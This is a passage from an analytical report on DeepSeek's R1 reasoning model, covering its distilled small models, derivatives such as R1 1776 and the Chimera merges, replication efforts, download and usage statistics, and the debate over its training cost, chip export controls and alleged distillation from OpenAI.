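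*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses DeepSeek's distilled 7B model as its evidence that distillation can teach a model new reasoning patterns. Given many attempts per problem, the distilled model could solve problems that its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could not. An RL-trained version of the same base could not solve problems beyond the base model's reach.

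### Outside mathematics and code

Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of DeepSeek's training examples and four of the five tests it reported for the distilled models. The 32B distilled model did much worse than R1 on general knowledge. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it scored 82% on MMLU against R1's 91%, which means it gave about twice as many wrong answers. Some of that gap is expected from a model one-twentieth of the size. It would be more worrying if distillation had made the small models worse at things they could already do.

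Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many of those fine-tuned on worked solutions had lost ability outside mathematics, while RL-trained models generally had not. To control for the many other differences between the models, the researchers then trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, one by imitating correct solutions from a larger model and the other by GRPO with a reward for the right answer.

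The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with RL. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation, the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with imitation but rose to 53.2% with RL. Imitation also lowered the LiveCodeBench score, from 29.7% to 21.9%. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word choices far more than RL did, including on unrelated questions. The benefit of RL looks a bit less general, though, because about three-fifths of the rise on the four tests came from one test where the base model had scored just 10%.

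DeepSeek's distilled models may not have suffered in the same way. The experiment used only mathematics, while 22% of DeepSeek's examples were general ones, such as writing and factual questions, which should help a student keep its other abilities. Two further studies suggest that distillation doesn't have to cause this damage. *X-Reasoner* (2025) fine-tuned a model on worked solutions from a general mix of subjects and found clear gains in other subjects, slightly larger overall than those from RL on mathematics. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same poor transfer as Huan and colleagues when it trained for the same short time, but the result changed with longer training.

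Neither study tested DeepSeek's six models, so the evidence on them is mostly indirect. In *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, DeepSeek's range of models came first on 21 of the 27 task types, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better on the other six, including common-sense questions, finding names in a text and, surprisingly, generating code. It is fair to credit the distilled models with large gains in mathematics and smaller ones in science and contest programming. Anyone who wanted a small model to summarise documents or fill in forms had little reason to switch to one of them.

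### The 8B model from R1-0528

DeepSeek distilled another model in May 2025, training Alibaba's new Qwen3-8B-Base on chains of thought from R1-0528. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B takes up about 4 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on many laptops. LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's claim that it matched Qwen3-235B, a model with almost 30 times as many parameters, on AIME 2024.

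Scores are also available for the original version. A reference page on the new model, also titled *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the scores in the first two columns below. DeepSeek reported the January R1's scores on the first three tests and LiveCodeBench alongside its May update.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | 8B distilled from R1-0528 | R1 (January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0% | 86.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
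| HMMT 2025 | – | 61.5% | 41.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.0% | 61.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 60.5% | 63.5% |

On these figures, a model one eighty-fourth the size of R1 had overtaken it in competition mathematics within about four months. Most of the credit belongs to Alibaba, whose Qwen3-8B was already close to R1 in that area before distillation. Distillation added nine or ten points in mathematics and nothing in science, where R1 kept a ten-point lead.

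Independent results for the 8B model are lower. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* reports Artificial Analysis scores of 65% on AIME and 63.7% on AIME 2025, which would put the model somewhat behind the original R1 rather than ahead of it. It also scored 1.5% on TerminalBench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. A laptop could now come close to R1 on short-answer exam problems but could not do this kind of work.

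## What others built from R1

Other developers began publishing models based on R1 within days. Some changed R1's weights, which they could do only because DeepSeek had published them. Some trained different models on R1's answers, which required only the API and DeepSeek's permission. Others repeated DeepSeek's training method on their own models, which required only the paper.

### Changing R1's weights

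On 18 February 2025, 29 days after R1 came out, the American search company Perplexity released a modified version called R1 1776. The original R1 refused some questions on subjects the Chinese government censors and answered others in line with the government's position. eWeek quotes Perplexity as saying it could not make use of R1's reasoning without first dealing with this. According to *R1 1776* (2025), an entry in the AI tool directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on answers that included a valid chain of thought.

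Perplexity's page for the R1 1776 weights describes a test with more than 1,000 questions, in which human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to dodge a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity called the new model unbiased and said it had kept R1's abilities in mathematics and reasoning. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and a test for evasiveness can't show that a model is unbiased.

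Perplexity retrained R1 to change what it refuses to answer, without DeepSeek's help. It sold the result, R1 1776, through its own API and published the new weights. A customer who dislikes a closed model's refusals can only complain to the developer. The retraining wasn't meant to improve R1's abilities, so R1 1776 didn't raise the capability floor, but it made R1 usable for people who would not have accepted the original.

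TNG Technology Consulting, a German firm, modified R1 without training it. R1 and V3 have the same architecture, so every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. A developer can build a new model by copying some blocks of parameters from each parent or by averaging them. On 27 April the firm released a merger of R1 and the March update of V3, described in its *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025). A second version in July added R1-0528 as a third parent. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1T2 Chimera* (2025) lists this version as roughly 20% faster than R1 and more than twice as fast as R1-0528. Microsoft also published a modified R1, called MAI-DS-R1.

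### Training other models on R1's answers

Cheap reasoning models existed before R1. Sky-T1, which its developers said cost $450 to train, was online by 9 January 2025 and was trained on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The first version of s1, a model from Stanford University and other institutions, was trained on output from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Neither used R1, so they should not be counted among the models it made possible.

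Both have a close counterpart that did use R1, and comparing each pair gives a rough idea of how good a teacher R1 was. The scores below come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models. All the models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | Parameters | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
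|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 32 billion | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | 32 billion | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| s1 | 32 billion | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1.1 | 32 billion | R1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 7 billion | R1 | 114,000 | 29.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 7 billion | R1 | about 1 million | 60.7% | 47.0% |
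| OpenThinker3-7B | 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.7% |

Bespoke-32B appeared within two days of R1. It scored 20 points higher than Sky-T1 on AIME 2024 with the same number of training examples, but hardly any higher in science. The two projects may have differed in more than the teacher model, so R1 may not account for all of the gain.

The s1 pair is a cleaner comparison because Muennighoff and colleagues kept the questions and the training procedure the same. They had started with 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, and picked 1,000 from across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which comes to $14 at the $2 rate used earlier. A week after releasing s1, they replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's and trained again. The score on AIME 2025 rose from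 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). They also tried solutions from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which did worse than R1's.

At DeepSeek's prices, a thousand R1 answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost about $22. Almost anyone with some technical skill could afford that, although the figure excludes the work of choosing the questions. Training on all 59,000 original questions did not give substantially better results than training on the chosen 1,000. The examples did not have to be right, either. The researchers graded 63.0% of R1's solutions in the set as correct, and only 53.6% of Gemini's. A model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 1,000 solutions, many of them wrong. The solutions probably taught it to reason at greater length using what it already knew, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the ability is already in the base model.

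Some of s1's results have held up better than others. The headline claim was that it beat o1-preview in competition mathematics by up to 27%, a relative figure based on scores of 56.7% and 44.6% on AIME 2024. On GPQA Diamond, s1 was almost 14 points behind o1-preview. To reach 56.7%, the researchers also kept the model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop. They presented this as a simple way to get better answers from more computing power, as OpenAI had done with o1. It helped s1 solve two more problems on AIME 2024. With s1.1, it made no improvement on either year's AIME but added three points on GPQA Diamond.

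Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, concludes that most of the apparent scaling came from the other half of the method, cutting the model's reasoning short. A model that has to stop early does worse, so scores rise with length even if extra thinking never takes the model beyond its normal performance. R1 and o1 learned through RL to make good use of longer reasoning, and Wu argues that s1 did not. The gain from switching to R1's solutions is better supported, because the researchers chose their questions before students sat AIME 2025. But the evidence comes from one exam of 30 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can change significantly between runs even with identical settings.

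Guha and colleagues instead used far more data. Their first large set had 114,000 questions, 89,000 of them in mathematics. R1 wrote the answers, and a program checked them where it could. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on their second set, of about a million examples, matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. DeepSeek had kept its 800,000 training examples private, but others built a public replacement within a few months.

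For the third set, they ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the process at a time and training a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples. Taking up to 16 answers per question from the teacher was an effective way to add data. Throwing out wrong answers made no significant difference, which agrees with the s1 results. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the same tests. So by June 2025 R1 was no longer the best open model for generating worked solutions, at least for training small models.

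OpenThinker3-7B, trained on QwQ-32B's answers, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, 15.3 points above DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The researchers had set that benchmark aside until their experiments were over. The model's reported lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond is less convincing, because Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Against DeepSeek's figure, the lead is 4.6 points. For someone with a laptop, OpenThinker3-7B was still real progress over what DeepSeek had released in January, but it was behind R1's 70.0% on AIME 2025 and behind the 8B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1-0528 about a week earlier.

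### Repeating the method

Few people could afford to repeat R1's training at full scale, so most attempts were small. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published TinyZero in January 2025. It used the R1-Zero recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one arithmetic game, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers put the cost at under $30 and reported that the model learned to check and revise its attempts.

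Countdown is close to ideal for RL, because a program can check any answer instantly and even a weak model sometimes gets one right. That may be why TinyZero succeeded where DeepSeek's own RL on small general models had not. TinyZero showed that the basic idea worked outside DeepSeek, but it didn't produce a model that was useful for mathematics.

DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, did produce one. This was the RL run mentioned earlier, which brought DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model close to o1-preview on AIME 2024 for about $4,500 in computing costs, by the developers' estimate. DeepScaleR therefore needed DeepSeek's weights as well as the published method.

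Hugging Face began Open-R1 to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had not released, especially the training data. The project produced a large set of mathematics problems with solutions written by R1, and Guha and colleagues took 600,000 checked examples from it for their second set. Both DeepScaleR and Open-R1 relied on R1's answers. Companies with strong base models, such as Alibaba, could use the recipe without those answers, but it is harder to tell what they took from the paper.

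### What the download counts measure

At the end of January 2025, the Hugging Face user fdaudens posted the best-known early count. In seven days, people had uploaded more than 550 new models based on DeepSeek's eight. Users had downloaded the new ones 2.5 million times and the originals 540,000 times.

Most of the 550 were compressed copies of what DeepSeek had released. The most popular was a compressed version of the 32B distilled model. One person may upload the same model at half a dozen levels of compression, and several people may do so independently. Unsloth, which specialises in such files, uploaded an ordinary copy of R1 under the same name, *DeepSeek-R1*, and separate versions compressed to as little as 1.58 bits per parameter. Such files are useful, but the number of uploads overstates how many new abilities, or even experiments, they represent.

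*R1*, a page by a user called Keyven, gave Hugging Face's download count for R1 as 2.75 million around mid-March 2025. Late that year, DeepSeek's own collection page, *DeepSeek-R1*, showed 1.21 million. A running total can't fall, so the counter must cover only a recent period, and its figures can't be added together or quoted as R1's lifetime total. On the same late-2025 page, the 32B distilled model had 2.47 million downloads, about twice as many as R1, while R1-Zero had 5,030. Interest in R1-Zero was thus largely confined to researchers, despite its mathematics scores.

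Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the more than two million models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. Automated software tests inflate the download counts of small models by fetching the same file repeatedly. People stay engaged with a new model for about six weeks on average. R1 became the most liked model on the site, but Hugging Face cautions that likes do not always reflect use.

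R1 also looks smaller next to the families it competed with. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 113,000 derivatives by March 2026, and a later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, puts the number at 151,448. The same report lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, another sign of how much of the total is repackaging. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that people downloaded the small Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025. Most people who wanted an open model to build on started from something other than R1, though small models are easier to use, so the downloads don't mean Qwen mattered hundreds of times more. Qwen's numbers also include some of R1's influence, since four of the six distilled R1 models were built on Qwen models.

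Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* (2025) reports that in its first month the merged model had only 4,500 downloads from Hugging Face but had processed about 100 billion tokens on a hosting service, where it typically ran on 200 GPUs.

### Who used R1, and for what

In a passing remark in an August 2026 article about benchmarks, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. They contrasted it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its money. If they are right about R1, its release raised the public capability floor only in theory, because anyone could download the model but nobody used it for such work.

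The best data on the other side come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from users and developers to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, counted 14.37 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's open models between November 2024 and November 2025. Qwen was second with 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama third with 3.96 trillion.

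The 14.37 trillion figure covers every DeepSeek model, and the study gives no total for R1 alone. V3 and R1 together made up more than half of all open-model tokens in the early part of the period. Much of that was probably V3, since all reasoning models together handled only a negligible share of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues also single out the March update of V3, not R1, as one of the platform's cheap and heavily used models. But R1 was still among the leading reasoning models a few weeks before the study ended, ten months after its release and long after better open models had come out.

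One known part of the total use of R1's descendants is that of TNG's merged models, which processed 1.13 trillion tokens, more than all of Moonshot's models. They averaged about 5 billion tokens a day from the first release to the end of November. Their use was still growing in the autumn and passed 10 billion tokens a day on 8 October, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *TNG Chimera model family* (2025). But by spring 2026, OpenRouter showed fewer than 13 million tokens a day for the free version of the July model.

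How people used DeepSeek's models partly supports Cloutier and colleagues. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of use, and programming and science only a small part. These categories date from May 2025 onwards and come from an automatic classifier that was applied to the start of about 0.25% of prompts. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period. R1's weakness with tools is a likely explanation, since a coding assistant has to open files and run tests.

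Token counts also overstate cheap models' share of spending. OpenRouter's users paid an average of $0.39 per million tokens for the March update of V3. At that price, the year's 14.37 trillion tokens would have cost about $5.7 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about five times as much per token, but people used it heavily, presumably because the work was worth the price to them.

R1 and models built from it did have some commercial use. Perplexity sold access to its version of R1. TNG reports that people used R1T Chimera mostly for chat and in two coding tools, Roo Code and Cline, so at least some programmers were working with a model built from R1. Role-play services are also a business, even if role-play isn't what people usually mean by economically valuable work. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) states that companies brought R1 directly into production, though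 it names none of them.

OpenRouter's records do not cover DeepSeek's own app and API, or organisations that run R1 on their own servers, where open weights have the clearest advantage. The available evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Cloutier and colleagues made: R1 had many users, but there is little sign that it did much professional work, especially work that needed several steps. This may be partly because open models are hard to deploy. In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling rather than a lack of capability.

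### Did R1 lead other developers to publish?

R1 may have had a larger effect through the models that other companies decided to release, as Hugging Face argues. By its account, most Chinese companies relied on closed models before R1 and were still debating whether to publish their own. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Chinese companies became noticeably more active between February and July 2025, just after R1.

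The timing fits but is weak evidence, because nearly everything in the industry was growing. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in the story of an open-source turning point. Its account also offers another explanation, that Chinese companies moved in the same direction without any agreement because they faced the same shortage of computing power and the same cost and regulatory pressures. Repository counts don't show why companies released models, and they include minor releases as well as major ones.

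Alibaba was already publishing weights before R1, so R1 can't explain that decision, though it may have affected how Alibaba trained Qwen3. Baidu is the strongest case for influence because it changed course completely. Moonshot is perhaps the most informative case. It described its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month that R1 came out, so it did not need DeepSeek to show it that RL worked. Afterwards, it became more willing to publish weights, as it did with Kimi K2 in July.

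R1 plausibly gave other companies more reason to release their models openly. Once R1 was free, a company whose closed model was no better had little left to protect. R1 had also brought a small firm worldwide attention that it could hardly have bought. R1 therefore probably brought some Chinese releases forward and caused a few that would not have happened otherwise, but most of the models would probably have been built anyway.

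The evidence for American developers is similarly mixed. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI had published open models for years before R1. The ATOM project, which campaigns for stronger American open models, cites DeepSeek and the momentum of Chinese models as a reason for its work. Deep Cogito, an American company, released Cogito v2.1 in November 2025 as a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's V3 rather than R1.

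OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, 197 days after R1. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. DeepSeek was the industry's main topic that week, so R1 very probably prompted the remark, but it is less certain that R1 decided the release. By August, OpenAI faced many strong Chinese open models, several of them better than the original R1, and Hugging Face notes that many Western organisations wanted a non-Chinese alternative.

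R1 explains less of a later development when more steps separate the two. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. By then each of those companies had its own customers, rivals and reasons to keep publishing.

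## The disputed cost of training R1

Much of the news coverage in the week after R1's release was about its training cost, usually given as about $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure for V3 a month earlier. Critics soon responded with estimates above $1 billion. Both numbers can be roughly right, because the $6 million is the cost of renting hardware for one training run, while the higher estimates count the value of all of the company's hardware.

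The cost of R1 matters to the capability floor because it affects how many other developers could afford to train and publish something better.

### The two bills DeepSeek published

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates the cost of V3's final training run from its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek first released such an estimate for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. The long version of *DeepSeek-R1* has the same numbers as the supplement.

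| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1's additional training** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

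V3's pre-training kept 2,048 H800s busy for about 54 days. R1-Zero then took 198 hours on 512 of the same chips, and R1 took about 80. (The paper also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would add some $16,000.)

The two costs total $5.87 million, and R1's own training accounts for 5% of that. R1 therefore cost $294,000 only for a developer who already has V3-Base. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this amount came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, but its subheading still gives $300,000 as the cost of making R1.

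Both cost figures cover only GPU time, not salaries, data collection and cleaning, or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek warned in the V3 report that its total also excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It reported no crashes that forced it to restart the final run, so the V3 figure omits no failed attempts at that stage, but it does leave out any earlier failures.

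The omissions are proportionally larger for R1. DeepSeek first tried its method on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, but does not give the cost. The table also omits the failed RL runs on smaller models, the abandoned experiments with tree search and step-by-step rewards, and the work of the people who rewrote and checked the examples. The bills also exclude the cost of the early R1-type model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

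Buying the chips would cost much more than renting them for one run. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* put 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost $41 million, seven times the reported cost of the run. Rent is a fair way to price one run, since DeepSeek could use the chips for something else afterwards, but a developer still needs access to a cluster of that size.

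### Checking the figures from outside

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Epoch AI examined the claim shortly after R1's release and found it implausible.

Its method was to estimate how many arithmetic operations V3 needed and compare that with what the reported GPUs could do. Of the six operations per parameter per token that training takes, two compute the model's prediction and four work out how to correct the weights. Only the 37 billion parameters in use for each token count, so V3's pre-training took

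$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

operations. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can do at most $1.5\times10^{15}$ operations a second at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, the chips must then have run at about 23% of their maximum speed.

That rate is mediocre, which counts against the suspicion that the true cost was hidden. Hiding it would have meant reporting too few GPU-hours, which would make the chips look implausibly efficient. Epoch AI concluded that the harder question was why the run had been so expensive.

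Its answer was communication between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts (blocks of parameters, of which the model uses a few for each token) across many GPUs, so nearly every token had to be sent to other GPUs and back at each layer. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens out would move about $10^{20}$ bytes over the whole run. If all of it went over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes a second per GPU, this step would take more than 11 days. Returning the tokens and correcting the weights would multiply that time several times over, possibly beyond the length of the entire run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by calculating while the data moved and by having each token use experts that were close together.

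As Amodei pointed out, nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Outsiders also can't confirm that the run took the hours the company reported, though anyone can count the parameters in the published weights. Some sceptics thought V3 was too good to have been trained with so little computing power. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did much worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better methods, many of which DeepSeek had described in earlier papers, and that seems a sufficient explanation.

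Before DeepSeek disclosed a cost for the reasoning stage, Epoch AI used the description of the training to estimate it at about $1 million. That was 3.4 times the figure DeepSeek later gave, and it was that close only because two large errors partly cancelled out.

Epoch AI assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and it named this as the main uncertainty. The real numbers were 32 questions with 16 answers each. R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers during training, compared with the 524 million that Epoch AI's assumptions imply. With Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer, that comes to about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, a hundredth of its estimate. But DeepSeek's GPU-hours for R1-Zero were about a fifth of the estimate, so the chips must have run at roughly 1% of their maximum speed, below even the 5% that Epoch AI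 had dismissed as unrealistic.

A likely reason is that a model writes its answers one token at a time, and a batch isn't finished until its longest answer is. *DeepSeek-R1* describes several measures to shorten this wait. If the chips were mostly idle, a later developer with better software could do the same RL for much less than DeepSeek paid.

### The hardware behind the run

The estimates above $1 billion come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million for operating them. (Deccan Herald reported the server figure as $1.3 billion.) Patel and colleagues were more confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

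They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They thought the rest were mostly H20s, a weaker chip made for China. DeepSeek shares these GPUs with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two firms use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The $1.6 billion therefore covers much more than R1 and should not be treated as the cost of the model. It is also wrong to treat the $5.6 million as the cost of the company.

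Patel and colleagues offer little public evidence for the count and refer readers to a product that SemiAnalysis sells. Amodei also mentioned 50,000 chips, but he took the number from SemiAnalysis and said he could not be sure of it, so his essay doesn't independently support it. Fifty thousand H800s could have supplied all 2.935 million GPU-hours for V3 and R1 in 59 hours. H20s are slower, and DeepSeek needed many of the chips for other work. But if the count is right, even a small share of the fleet, over a year, would have given its researchers many times the computing power used in the final runs.

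This probably accounts for most of the missing cost. Patel and colleagues give the example of multi-head latent attention, which took a team several months to develop and cuts the memory V3 needs for the text it is processing by about 93%. They put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and mention alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even at an assumed average of $200,000, 150 people would cost $30 million a year, or five times the two published bills combined.

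The first R1 paper did not mention computing power. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the amount would have revealed that the company had more GPUs than people thought. The later disclosure gives 512 GPUs, a quarter of the number DeepSeek had already reported for V3, so unless that disclosure is false, the figure would not have revealed any extra GPUs.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

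Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and had been campaigning for stricter controls on chip exports to China. But his essay makes the most careful case that the cost was unremarkable, and in it he accepts DeepSeek's $6 million figure for the sake of argument.

Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's millions should be compared with the cost of one training run, not with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Anthropic had done that training 9 to 12 months before his essay.

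He then estimated what a similar model ought to cost by the end of 2024. In his view, better methods and hardware were making a given level of ability about four times cheaper each year. He also judged V3 to be worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by an amount that would halve the cost of training. On the trend, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models:

$$\text{expected cost}=\frac{\text{cost of the older model}}{4\times2}.$$

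On the expected trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million fits that trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $3.8 million, and DeepSeek was slightly behind the trend. If Sonnet cost $60 million, V3 should have cost $7.5 million, and DeepSeek was slightly ahead. Amodei himself judged the result "on-trend at best".

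The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which he called a guess. In 2020, he and his colleagues had measured a rate of only about 1.68 a year for improvements in algorithms alone. At that rate, V3 should have cost about $9 million if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead. But Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of fourfold yearly progress, and the rate had plausibly risen since 2020. The factor of two for V3's weaknesses is harder to check because it relies partly on Anthropic's internal tests.

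A more modest version of his claim is secure. DeepSeek trained a model close to American models 7 to 10 months older for perhaps 5 to 10 times less money, not hundreds of times less. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. According to Amodei, the saving was expected, and the new part was that a Chinese company was the first to show it.

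He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting. The leading companies had so far spent little on RL for reasoning, so increasing the spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 later supported his account. He argued that anyone with a strong base model could catch up cheaply for a short time, but predicted that this would quickly end as companies raised their RL budgets to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. Open models were still only months behind the closed ones in 2026, so either the larger budgets did not stop the followers from keeping up or the followers found the money too.

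### Which chips DeepSeek used

The American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply. The H800 has the same computing power as the prohibited H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly, at about 100 gigabytes a second instead of 225, according to Epoch AI. The government banned the H800 too in October 2023 but still allowed the H20 as of January 2025.

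DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on H800s, which Amodei thought had probably reached China before they were banned. Its A100s may also have been acquired legally, since High-Flyer bought 10,000 of them in 2021. The dispute over export rules is mainly about the roughly 10,000 H100s that Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek could use. It was never legal to export H100s to China, so Amodei reasoned that any DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. He also noted that NVIDIA had called DeepSeek's advances fully compliant with the controls.

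The published training runs did not require smuggled chips. V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, a fifth of the H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate. DeepSeek could have used H100s in earlier research, which neither cost figure covers, but no public evidence links them to R1.

People drew opposite conclusions about the export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the rules may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there have had to learn to do more with limited computing power. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips fits this argument, since the H800 is limited by slow communication. But the mixture-of-experts design and the memory savings are useful on any chip, and American companies pursue them too. Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause and attributed the results to talented engineers with a fairly large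 number of chips.

He also argued that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion, and he expected the most advanced systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips. On this view, R1 is not evidence that the controls failed, and the mix of chips in DeepSeek's fleet suggests they had some effect, since an unrestricted company would have bought only H100s.

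Both sides may be partly right, because they are discussing different amounts of computing power. Export controls can plausibly slow a country that wants millions of chips, but they are unlikely to prevent a two-month training run on 2,048 chips. A run of that size was enough to raise the capability floor in January 2025.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's answers?

If DeepSeek used a rival's model as a teacher, its costs exclude what the rival paid to develop that model. OpenAI began raising concerns about this privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories through distillation. OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences. That accusation concerns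 the training of R1's successors, so it is at most indirect evidence about R1.

In reply, *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. Some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add any in the final phase of pre-training. Its researchers also told the *Nature* referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

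Some of the general examples in R1's fine-tuning data came from the unpublished set that DeepSeek had used for V3. Neither denial clearly covers that set, because it is neither pre-training data nor a collection of reasoning examples. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

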